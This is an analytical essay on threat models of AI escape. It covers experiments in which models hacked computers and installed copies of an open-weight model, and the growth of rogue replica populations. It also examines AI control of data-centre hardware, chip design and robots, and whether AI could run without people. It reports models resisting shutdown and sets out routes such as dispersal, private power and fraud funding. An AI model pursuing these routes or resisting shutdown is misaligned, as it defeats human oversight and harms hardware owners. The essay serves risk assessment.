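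In May 2026 Palisade Research, which had earlier tested models' resistance to shutdown, reported an experiment in which models had to both break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, and that of OpenAI's from 0 to 33 per cent. The new copies could then attack another machine and install a further copy.

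Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude could install another developer's model. To copy itself, Claude would first have to take its own weights from Anthropic.

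The conditions were also unusually easy. The researchers told the models to replicate, gave them suitable tools and chose computers with deliberate security flaws. The Qwen file that Live Science describes was about 119 GB, less than an eighth the size of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Jeff Watkins, a consultant, told Live Science that something as powerful as Claude Mythos could not yet replicate itself because it needs too much hardware.

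The attack on Hugging Face two months later weakened one of these reservations, because the target was a real company with real defences. It did not show whether an agent could keep a large model running on stolen accelerators for weeks while their owner was looking for it. AISI found models weak at this stage, and I expect it to remain the hardest because defenders have more time to respond.

### Weights that nobody can recall

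Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models, which include Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are already impossible to recall, because a developer can remove the files from its own website but can't delete the copies on other people's disks. AISI notes that developers can't fix flaws in those copies either, and that users can easily remove a model's trained refusals.

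Barnett distinguishes between publishing weights and sharing them with a small group. If only a small group has the weights, the authorities might step in before they spread further, although it would be extremely difficult to make sure that nobody had already passed them on. After thousands of downloads, there is no list of who has copies. The authorities could then only control the hardware, for example with chips that need a licence to run, or make using the model a crime and accept that some people would use it anyway.

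Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Estimates of the lag published in 2024 and 2025 range from about three months to more than a year, depending on the measure. Palisade's experiment suggests that the lag is less than a year for hacking and self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports a success rate of 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that ran on a single accelerator. Anthropic's best model had reached 6 per cent a year earlier, and OpenAI's newest did no better than Qwen.

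The lag limits what a company can achieve by switching off a dangerous closed model. If the danger comes from abilities that other developers will soon match, the shutdown gives the world some months to prepare, after which a model with the same abilities may be permanently available on the internet. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer. It would be valuable if people used it to repair vulnerable software or persuade other developers not to publish their models.

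Publishing weights also has a benefit that makes a ban harder to agree on. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has its own copy, so it can keep using the model even if a supplier goes bankrupt, changes its prices or falls out with the government. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model.

### What computer worms can teach

People have tried to clear self-copying software off the world's computers before. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses it was meant to get instructions from, so its makers largely lost the use of it. But in 2015, Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology reported that about a million machines were still infected and that national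 clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

The police did better with Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into companies' networks. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over the servers that controlled it, and in April they used the servers to delete it from the infected machines. By November criminals were spreading it again. The clean-up had worked, but some of the people who knew how to run Emotet were still free and had the code.

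A self-copying AI could pose a similar problem, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). But Conficker lasted partly because it took up well under a megabyte on ordinary computers, and their owners saw nothing wrong. The 4-bit model is more than 500,000 times larger and can run at a useful speed only on expensive machines. Someone else's use of a $200,000 server slows or stops the owner's own work.

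People may also notice the model being moved. Sending 500 GB over a household connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours. The data centre where the weights start out could send them over a 10-gigabit link in under seven minutes, so their size offers less protection there. But an operator can limit how fast data leaves the building, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this for the systems that hold its weights.

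In other ways an AI would be harder to clean up than a worm. Conficker's makers had to write each new version themselves, whereas an AI could respond to the defenders on its own. It might not need outside orders, and then defenders would have no addresses to block. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but think that tracking down one that had spread to personal computers could be effectively impossible.

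So much depends on how small a dangerous model can be. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits each and fit on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. Millions of people own such cards. A model of that size is much less capable than the best ones, but small models keep improving. If one ever became capable enough to be dangerous on its own, the comparison with worms would fit much better, and searchers would lose most of the advantages they have today.

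### Populations that nobody runs

METR analysed the threat of rogue replication in 2024. Barnett draws on its work to describe AI systems that obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives the task its members started with. No single organisation would have the authority to shut it down everywhere.

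Whether such a population would grow depends on how quickly the copies replicate and how quickly people shut them down. Suppose that each copy makes *n* attempts to replicate before somebody shuts it down, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Each copy then produces *n* × *s* new copies on average, and the population grows if this number is above 1.

At a success rate of 6 per cent, each copy would need to make 17 attempts for the population to grow. At 33 per cent it would need four, and at 81 per cent two. Palisade measured these rates on computers meant to be easy targets, so rates against real targets would presumably be lower. By the same formula, defenders don't have to find every copy at once. If they hold the average number of successors per copy to 0.8, a population of 100 falls to about 11 after ten rounds. They do have to continue until no copies are left, which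 the Conficker clean-up never achieved.

Money also limits how many copies could run. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, a copy of the 8-bit model costs about $280,000 a year to run, and 10,000 copies cost $2.8 billion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024, so 10,000 copies funded by fraud would need to take about a sixth of that amount each year. They could earn some of the money honestly or steal computing power instead, but theft would give the machines' owners a reason to look for them. A few dozen copies would be much easier to finance, so a small, lasting population is more plausible than a vast one.

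Watkins thinks the more likely danger for now is criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary hacking. Live Science also mentions a September 2025 paper arguing that an agent's ability to copy itself matters less than its aims, persistence and access. Barnett partly agrees, accepting that some systems might spread widely without being able to do much harm. But neither point makes the copies easier to remove, and criminals could deliberately release a self-replicating agent that they would be no more able to recall than anyone else.

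An AI may also have no reason to copy itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) questions whether an agent escapes when its weights are copied to another machine. If each copy is a separate agent, the original gains nothing when a copy escapes, just as a prisoner stays in jail even if his twin is free. The evidence is mixed. In one of Palisade's earlier experiments, models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may instead have read the warning as a hint that they should stay on.

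The objection has less force against an agent whose goal is to get something done, such as making money or finishing a project, because anything that continues the work serves that goal, whether or not it counts as the same agent. Instead of copying its own weights, the agent could even install an open-weight model with suitable instructions, as Claude did in Palisade's test. The work would then go on even if the developer erased every copy of the original model.

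## What AI systems can change in their own hardware

An AI system that spreads to other people's computers still runs on machines that people built and can unplug. It would need control over the hardware itself to change that, and AI systems already have some. They adjust the cooling in data centres, design parts of the chips that later models run on, and steer robots in factories. Most of this control does little to keep a system running against people's wishes.

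### Operating the building

The AI that operates a data centre is rarely the same system as the AI that runs in its racks. A cooling controller is a fairly small program trained on the building's own sensor readings. It often needs only a server or two (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). A chatbot running in the same building normally has no access to the chillers.

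The best-known AI cooling controller is Google's. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, traces the industry's standard benchmark to 2016, when Google reported using up to 40 per cent less energy for cooling. It warns that such figures are hard to compare and may not predict what another building would save. In 2016 Google's system only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In 2018 Google let it act directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy. Separate software checked those settings against the operators' limits, and the operators could take back control at any time.

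Other companies use similar limits. According to *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), a learning system at Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, makes small changes to the airflow, and guardrails keep its recommendations within a safe range. Vigilent, which has sold cooling controls since 2008, told Smolaks that its product had never caused an outage. If the AI develops a fault, the cooling goes to full power.

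*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators which decisions they would leave to an AI adequately trained on past data.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and ranking alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
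| Changing the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the decisions listed | 6% | 9% |

These answers measure only willingness. In September 2025 Smolaks knew of no product that automatically changed a building's electrical or mechanical configuration. He lists operators' usual objections, including losing control, being unable to see how the software reached a decision, and having nobody to hold responsible for the result. Operators also gain little from a slightly lower electricity bill if the software lets a hall full of accelerators overheat even once.

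Software can also adjust how much power the chips use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, a program from Emerald AI cut the power consumption of 256 accelerators by a quarter for three hours while the electricity grid was busy, by slowing or pausing work that customers had marked as able to wait. In maintenance, AI mostly gives advice. For example, it may predict that a pump will fail, but a technician replaces it.

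Operators have a reason to hand more control to AI, since more than half of those whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had trouble finding qualified people. In January the Uptime Institute expected AI automation to move gradually from trials into daily operation, with people in the loop for now. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises the worry that staff will get worse at the work as AI takes over more of the decisions. Switching off the AI controller is safe only if somebody still knows how to run the building without it.

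An AI can operate hardware without permission. OpenAI's agents were running other people's servers in July. But they controlled only the software on those servers and could not have stopped anyone from pulling out the cables.

### Designing the chips

AI has gone further in chip design. One of its first jobs was floorplanning, which means placing a chip's main blocks so that the wires between them stay short. In 2020, Google researchers introduced a floorplanning program that learned by trial and reward, and they described it in *Nature* the following year. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that the program, by then called AlphaChip, had produced "superhuman" layouts for three generations of Google's AI chips.

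Other specialists disputed the *Nature* paper's results. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, wrote that the paper omitted most of the inputs needed to reproduce them. He cited two independent evaluations in which the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older technique that improves a layout through random changes. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the critics in one study had not run the method as published. According to Google's account in Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, the critics skipped the program's practice on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Google also says that *Nature* investigated and found in its favour. However, an expert who had reviewed the paper withdrew his commentary praising it, and Google did not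 provide benchmark results when *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, asked for them.

Both sides had interests to protect. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells rival design software. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than anyone else's. Whether they are better hardly matters to the question of control, because AlphaChip only arranges blocks that engineers have already designed.

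Language models have since taken over more of the work. NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* describes what the university calls the first manufactured chip that people designed by conversing with a language model. By December 2025, an agent could design a simple processor on its own. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout file in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor performed about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

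Like an engineer, the agent wrote a proposal, reviewed it, wrote the circuit description and ran test programs, comparing each result with a trusted simulator. When a register held the wrong value, the agent traced this to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and fixed the fault. But it used a layout kit made for research, which no factory uses to make chips. The technology site devtake reports that the team says it would still take five to ten experts to prepare the design for a real factory.

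*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), from the same team, reports an 80-hour run in which a newer version designed an accelerator for part of a language model's work, starting from a published algorithm and about a page of instructions. The instructions told it to skip error handling. It could test the full model only on very short texts because of a lack of simulation servers. That is a serious gap in testing, because nobody can patch a mistake in the hardware once a chip is made. The stencils for printing one advanced design cost over $30 million, and bringing a leading chip to market costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months.

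The newest example, announced in November, is Frostbite, a general-purpose processor from the start-up Architect Labs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that people chose the programs the processor had to run well, and AI agents chose a design quite unlike ordinary processors. The company claims that Frostbite does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core, which it cannot name for legal reasons, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that the agents had not tuned the design for. Both figures come from simulation. The agents' first plan was 141 pages long and contained many physically impossible numbers.

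Synopsys plans to put a set of seven chip-design agents on general sale by the end of 2026, Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. People still decide what to build and when it is finished. In the experiment in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and modified all the circuit descriptions, but a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

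### One chip from file to rack

OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator chip for running trained models, is the best case to follow because it has been built. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI Jalapeño* by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited the company's laboratory. The description of how the work was divided comes mainly from OpenAI (2026).

| Stage | Date | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and design | Mid-2024 to November 2025 | OpenAI's engineers, helped by its models; Broadcom turned the design into a physical layout |
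| Manufacture and packaging | November 2025 to about May 2026 | The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, with memory probably from Samsung |
| Testing on real chips | From about May 2026 | OpenAI's engineers, with models writing much of the software |
| Revised version | In the factory in August 2026 | TSMC |
| First use in data centres | Planned for the end of 2026 | Celestica supplies boards and racks; data-centre partners house them |
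| Large numbers | During 2027, most of them late in the year | The same companies |

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start with the first hiring. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, a chip of this sort usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, and Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier customers' chips. AI can therefore account for only part of the 9 to 15 months saved.

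The models' work was valuable but narrow. They proposed smaller versions of the circuits that add and multiply, and engineers tested them. In August OpenAI said these changes shrank the chip's two main arithmetic units by 8 and 10 per cent, but in a later account it estimates about 13 and 10 per cent. OpenAI also says that AMD has put some changes proposed by OpenAI's models into a design already sent for manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that OpenAI has never claimed that AI invented Jalapeño's architecture.

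Even if AI had cut the design time to nothing, Jalapeño would still have needed about 13 months to get from finished design file to first planned use, and roughly two years to reach large numbers. During that time the design passes through several companies, any of which could refuse to continue. The models that helped with the design also get no direct hardware improvement from it, because they ran on Nvidia's chips and will run on Jalapeño only if OpenAI moves them there.

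### Circuits that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit can be changed without waiting for a factory to make a new chip. It contains a large grid of simple logic cells, and a configuration file sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. Loading a new file changes the circuit within seconds. Some FPGAs can replace part of their circuitry while the rest keeps working, so a program running on the chip could modify its own hardware.

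In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex set out to produce a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz electrical tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells of an FPGA and no clock. A computer generated 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the chip and scored how well its output separated the tones. It then made the next 50 by combining the better ones and adding random changes. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

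Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. It did worse when he disabled certain cells, even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. It apparently used electrical effects that designers normally try to suppress. It also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and needed further evolution to recover. Such close dependence on particular hardware would be a handicap for any system that relied on copying itself to survive.

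Redwood, another design from Architect Labs, is the modern counterpart. The company says that two human architects wrote the specification and its AI system used it to design and check an accelerator in under two weeks. iXBT's Russian-language report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* adds that when the specification changed, a new version was running on an FPGA within 48 hours. The developers then ran the language model Qwen3 on Redwood and used it to look for improvements to its own operations, and it found several. This is probably the closest anyone has come to an AI redesigning the hardware it runs on, though people arranged the experiment and iXBT rightly calls it far narrower than what people usually mean by self-improvement.

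Rewiring also has a price. On the FPGA, a small version of Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second with a small Qwen model, against 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer for robots. Architect Labs projects 49 for a manufactured version. That is almost exactly what results from raising the FPGA's clock speed to the Jetson's:

12.1 × 1,020 MHz ÷ 250 MHz ≈ 49.

The claim that Redwood beats Nvidia therefore depends on a chip that does not exist yet. However an AI rearranges an FPGA, it cannot add cells or memory. It may be able to route signals around a broken cell, which is a modest form of self-repair, but it cannot replace the power supply.

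### Robots that make and mend

To repair or manufacture hardware without people, an AI system would need robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Most repeat a fixed movement in a space designed around them. Humanoid robots, which might be able to use rooms and tools made for people, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025.

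Robotic arms have fetched tapes inside data centres' storage libraries for decades. Alibaba has used a robot that finds and replaces failed hard disks, and some operators send four-legged robots round the building to read gauges and look for hot spots. These jobs suit robots because the disks slide out and the routes stay the same. Working in a crowded server rack is much harder because cables bend unpredictably and hide the parts behind them, connectors need a delicate push, and a speck of dirt can spoil an optical link. Microsoft's researchers have worked on robots that handle such links, but technicians still do most of this work.

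Chip plants are only partly automated. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed pods, so people seldom touch the wafers, but people still maintain the machines. In December 2024 Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, introduced a robot arm called Dextro for some of the maintenance, such as tightening bolts precisely and cleaning residue from chamber walls. A technician brings it to the machine and operates it. Engineers still have to find out why a machine has begun to spoil wafers.

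Robots also help to make robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to make parts for new ones since the early 2000s, and can reportedly leave some lines unattended for weeks. But people set up, supply and repair those lines, and humanoid robots are not yet ready to take over that work. The start-up Figure tested its robots at a BMW factory for 11 months in 2025, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The company said afterwards that the forearm had been the part most likely to fail. In early 2026 the Chinese maker UBTech said its humanoids were 30 to 50 per cent as productive as human workers, and only on certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

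Robots can work through the night, so half a person's speed may be enough for some purposes. They would also have to fix whatever goes wrong, including faults in each other, which is harder. None of the robots described here is close to doing that, let alone running the whole supply chain without people.

### Whether any of this makes a system harder to stop

An AI able to improve its own hardware could not make itself indestructible that way, because better chips still need electricity. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as rival systems, but it stops just as quickly as they do when somebody opens the circuit breaker.

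Better chip design can help an AI system indirectly, because chips that need less power and memory would let a capable model run on smaller, cheaper machines, which are more numerous and harder to find. A model that helped to design a chip might also leave a security weakness in it that reviewers missed. Either could matter only after people had made and installed the chips, and neither gives the system its own source of power.

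Hardware control could help a system survive through spare capacity, dispersal, its own power supply or physical defence. These need different degrees of control.

| Route | Control it needs | Whether an AI system has it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Operating the machines; producing them, once the spares run out | Automatic software does this for its owners; no AI system produces its own spares |
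| Dispersal | Operating machines at many sites | Partly: agents have broken into other computers and installed models in tests |
| Own power supply | Operating the generators; repairing and fuelling them to last | Some sites have the generators, but people own and run them |
| Physical defence | Operating locks, vehicles or weapons already there, or producing them | No known case at a data centre |

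Spare capacity already works well against accidents. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. But spares run out unless someone replaces them, and those in the same building share its power supply and entrances, so they are little help against somebody who wants to shut the site down.

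Dispersal is the most realistic route for a current system, but it depends on ordinary, interchangeable hardware. Thompson's circuit suggests that a system that had redesigned its chips to suit itself could run on fewer other machines.

A data centre that generates its own power can keep running when the electricity company cuts it off. Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, relies heavily on generation at the site because its connection to the grid lags far behind, according to Shan and colleagues. If a site burns gas, though, the gas usually arrives through a pipeline, which people could shut off at a valve.

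Solar panels need no fuel. The eight-accelerator server that can hold a trillion-parameter model uses about 11 kilowatts. If panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, and 200 watts per square metre in full sun, the server needs

11 kW ÷ 0.2 ÷ 0.2 kW per m² = 275 m²,

slightly more than a tennis court, plus about 150 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. One copy on a remote farm is therefore physically possible, if somebody buys the equipment, installs it and replaces what breaks. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 25 square kilometres of panels, which anyone could see from the air.

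Physical defence is currently the least realistic route. A system that operated a building's electronic locks might delay a technician, but people outside could still cut the mains supply or break in with heavy tools. To hold them off for long, the system would need machines able to use force, which people would have to put under its control or it would have to make itself. Hardened or orbital sites would be harder to reach, but people would have to build them.

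The routes also conflict, because a system with generators, workshops and defences would be easier to find, while one spread across other people's computers depends on their owners for electricity and repairs.

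## Whether AI hardware could keep running without people

Spare servers, hidden copies and private generators can keep an AI system running for a while, but people still have to deliver fuel, repair machines and make new ones. How close AI is to doing this work itself therefore matters a great deal.

### The whole chain

Cotra, who works at METR, tests for self-sufficiency by asking whether, if every human suddenly died, the AI population could keep copying itself with the chips, power stations, factories and robots already in place.

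To keep running without people, an AI would first need robots to maintain its electricity supply, its chips and the buildings around them. It could grow for a time without new hardware by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same machines. After that it would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines (which print patterns using light), and construct buildings for the finished chips and new sources of power. Every step needs equipment from other industries. A mining robot contains motors, gears and chips, for example, so the mine and the chip plant depend on each other.

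Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on what AI systems actually do as well as what they could do. An AI able to run power stations is not self-sufficient if people still run them. She doubts that the AI industry would leave such abilities unused for more than a couple of years, because companies would make their products faster and more cheaply by using them.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something, however slowly, with no people involved. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, as in chess, human involvement only makes the results worse. She argues that no major industry has reached even the first stage. Modern farms would lose most of their output without machinery but all of it without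 people, because combine harvesters would stand idle.

To be minimally self-sufficient, AIs would only need to be adequate at everything that goes into producing and running AI. They could make chips at a small fraction of today's rate and still survive. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

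### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported for years on self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*.

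Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still haven't spread that widely, although he can't think of any major breakthrough they needed. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

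He also doubts that such a prototype is near, because human hands have a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and nobody has built anything comparable. He is just as concerned about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, and better software might make many of them useful. She expects physical work to follow the pattern of intellectual work. Developers first automated narrow tasks such as chess, then used training on a very broad range of material to automate coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. She also sees a second route, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory research and develop tiny,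 partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but thinks it might take decades.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

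Lee is more convincing about present robots, which need frequent help and do only a few jobs well. But his examples are weaker evidence about the future Cotra forecasts. Ordinary engineers developed the lunch robots for a business with thin margins, whereas Cotra assumes that AI far more capable than today's will do much of the engineering for an industry short of chips. If that assumption is wrong, most of her case for a ten-year timeline fails.

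Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra would also want to see a graph of improvement in robotic hands, steady progress in general-purpose robotics, and robots taking over more of the tasks in chip plants and power production. Lee focuses on cost and ease of repair. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even if they had poor hands, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

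If a chip maker replaced 95 per cent of its workers with robot arms bolted to the floor, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised robots and hire people for the rest.

### Machines that nobody repairs

If people disappeared tomorrow, the existing chips would begin to fail one by one. Duffy, in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, a CNN report from December 2025, gives an estimate by the data scientist David Bader that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail in a year, compared with about 5 per cent of the central processing units (CPUs) in ordinary computers. If nobody replaced the failures, 100,000 accelerators would after five years come down to

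100,000 × 0.91⁵ ≈ 62,000.

This is only an illustration, because measured failure rates vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a model first sold in 2018. The team tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, and only one GPU failed during the year they ran the cluster.

Older hardware did much worse. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average, though the replacements fitted in 2017 lasted much longer, so the first batch may have been unusually poor. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of those failures needed the vendor to repair them.

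*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that GPU problems caused 58.7 per cent of the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run. If every one of those problems had been a permanent failure, the GPUs would have failed at a rate of about 10 per cent a year, which is close to Bader's figure, but not all of them were permanent.

| Evidence | Lost in a year | Left from 100,000 after five years |
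|---|---|---|
| Second-hand V100s | 0.8% | 96,000 |
| Bader's estimate | 9% | 62,000 |
| Llama 3, counting every GPU problem as a dead GPU | 10% | 59,000 |
| IBM at 2% a month, with no repairs | 22% | 30,000 |
| Titan | 30% | 17,000 |
| IBM at 5% a month, with no repairs | 46% | 5,000 |

The IBM rows are probably too pessimistic because they count every fault as permanent. The V100 row may be too optimistic because it is based on one failure, which is too few to establish a rate. But even 5,000 accelerators could run about 300 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, if they could still work together.

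Many faults need no new parts. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in a year and cleared 50 of them by resetting something. Software can often do the resetting, but only if somebody has set it up to. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. Some faults there stopped a GPU until someone reset it by hand or rebooted the machine. One memory error went on for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset.

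*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and that hardware caused 78 per cent of them. If each hardware fault had permanently disabled a server, half the servers would have been lost in about 13 months. Meta's automation isolated faulty servers and cleared many temporary faults with a reboot. An AI population could do the same, but broken servers would still need repair.

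AI can also work out which repairs a machine needs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has used for six months in more than 50 clusters. Each machine has over 100 replaceable parts. When a machine fails its tests, the system examines the results and a map of how the parts connect, then recommends a repair, sometimes just unplugging a component and plugging it back in. Google reports that this has cut downtime by 18.3 per cent on machines with GPUs and by 16.1 per cent on those with its own chips. A technician still carries out the repair, and experts take over when several attempts have failed. This fits Cotra's expectation that the mental part of physical work can advance quickly, but it doesn't answer Lee's question about hands.

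Without people to move parts, even the working chips become awkward to use. Suppose the 62,000 surviving chips were spread at random over 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. Only about 2 per cent of the servers, fewer than 300, would still have all eight working. A technician would move good chips into complete sets. Without one, software can partly compensate by dividing a model among many machines. Cao and colleagues spread a 70-billion-parameter model over as many as 80 GPUs, but their whole cluster then produced only about 1,500 tokens a second, compared with 37,000 from eight of Nvidia's recent B200s.

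### What fails first

Failures in the parts around a chip can make it unusable long before it wears out. In Cao and colleagues' cluster, five of the 32 CPUs failed. Each CPU served four GPUs, so without replacements these failures would have cut off about 20 working GPUs, while only one GPU itself failed. On a larger scale, Cui and colleagues' system had eight complete outages in 855 days, none caused by GPU errors. Three came from the network, two from file systems and two from maintenance, and the last followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

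Suppose that a data centre needs six things to keep working: electricity from outside, the equipment that distributes it, cooling, water, a network and storage. Give each a 90 per cent chance of getting through a month without human attention, independently of the others. The 90 per cent is invented, as there seem to be no published measurements of how long a large data centre runs unattended. The chance that all six last is

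- for one month: 0.9⁶ ≈ 53 per cent
- for one year: 0.9⁷² ≈ 0.05 per cent, or about 1 in 2,000.

On these figures, the site has an even chance of stopping within 33 days. At Bader's failure rate, it would take more than seven years for half the accelerators to fail. For the site to be as likely as a single accelerator to last five years, each of the six systems would need a 99.87 per cent chance of surviving each month.

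For some of them, 90 per cent is generous. A coal-fired power station stops when it runs out of coal, and a data centre's own diesel is meant to last only days. A solar-powered site that needs no water might do much better. Having many sites also helps. If 1,000 of them each had a 0.05 per cent chance of lasting the year, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. This assumes that the sites fail independently, but data centres on the same grid would lose power together.

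### Replacing what breaks

An AI population can last only if it replaces its hardware at least as fast as it loses it. If it has *N* working accelerators and loses a fraction *d* of them each year, the number it makes and installs in a year, *B*, must satisfy

*B* ≥ *d* × *N*.

If 9 per cent of 100,000 accelerators had to be replaced each year, that would be 9,000 a year, or about 25 a day. The world already makes millions a year. But a plant that can make even one advanced chip is enormous and depends on thousands of suppliers, so a small AI population could not simply build a small version of the industry.

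The same condition applies to pumps, transformers, lithography machines and the robots that maintain them. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If a site needed 1,000 robots and replaced each of them weekly, it would use 52,000 a year, more than three times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025. If each robot lasted five years, the site would need only 200 a year. Making robots last longer could therefore do more for self-sufficiency than making them smarter.

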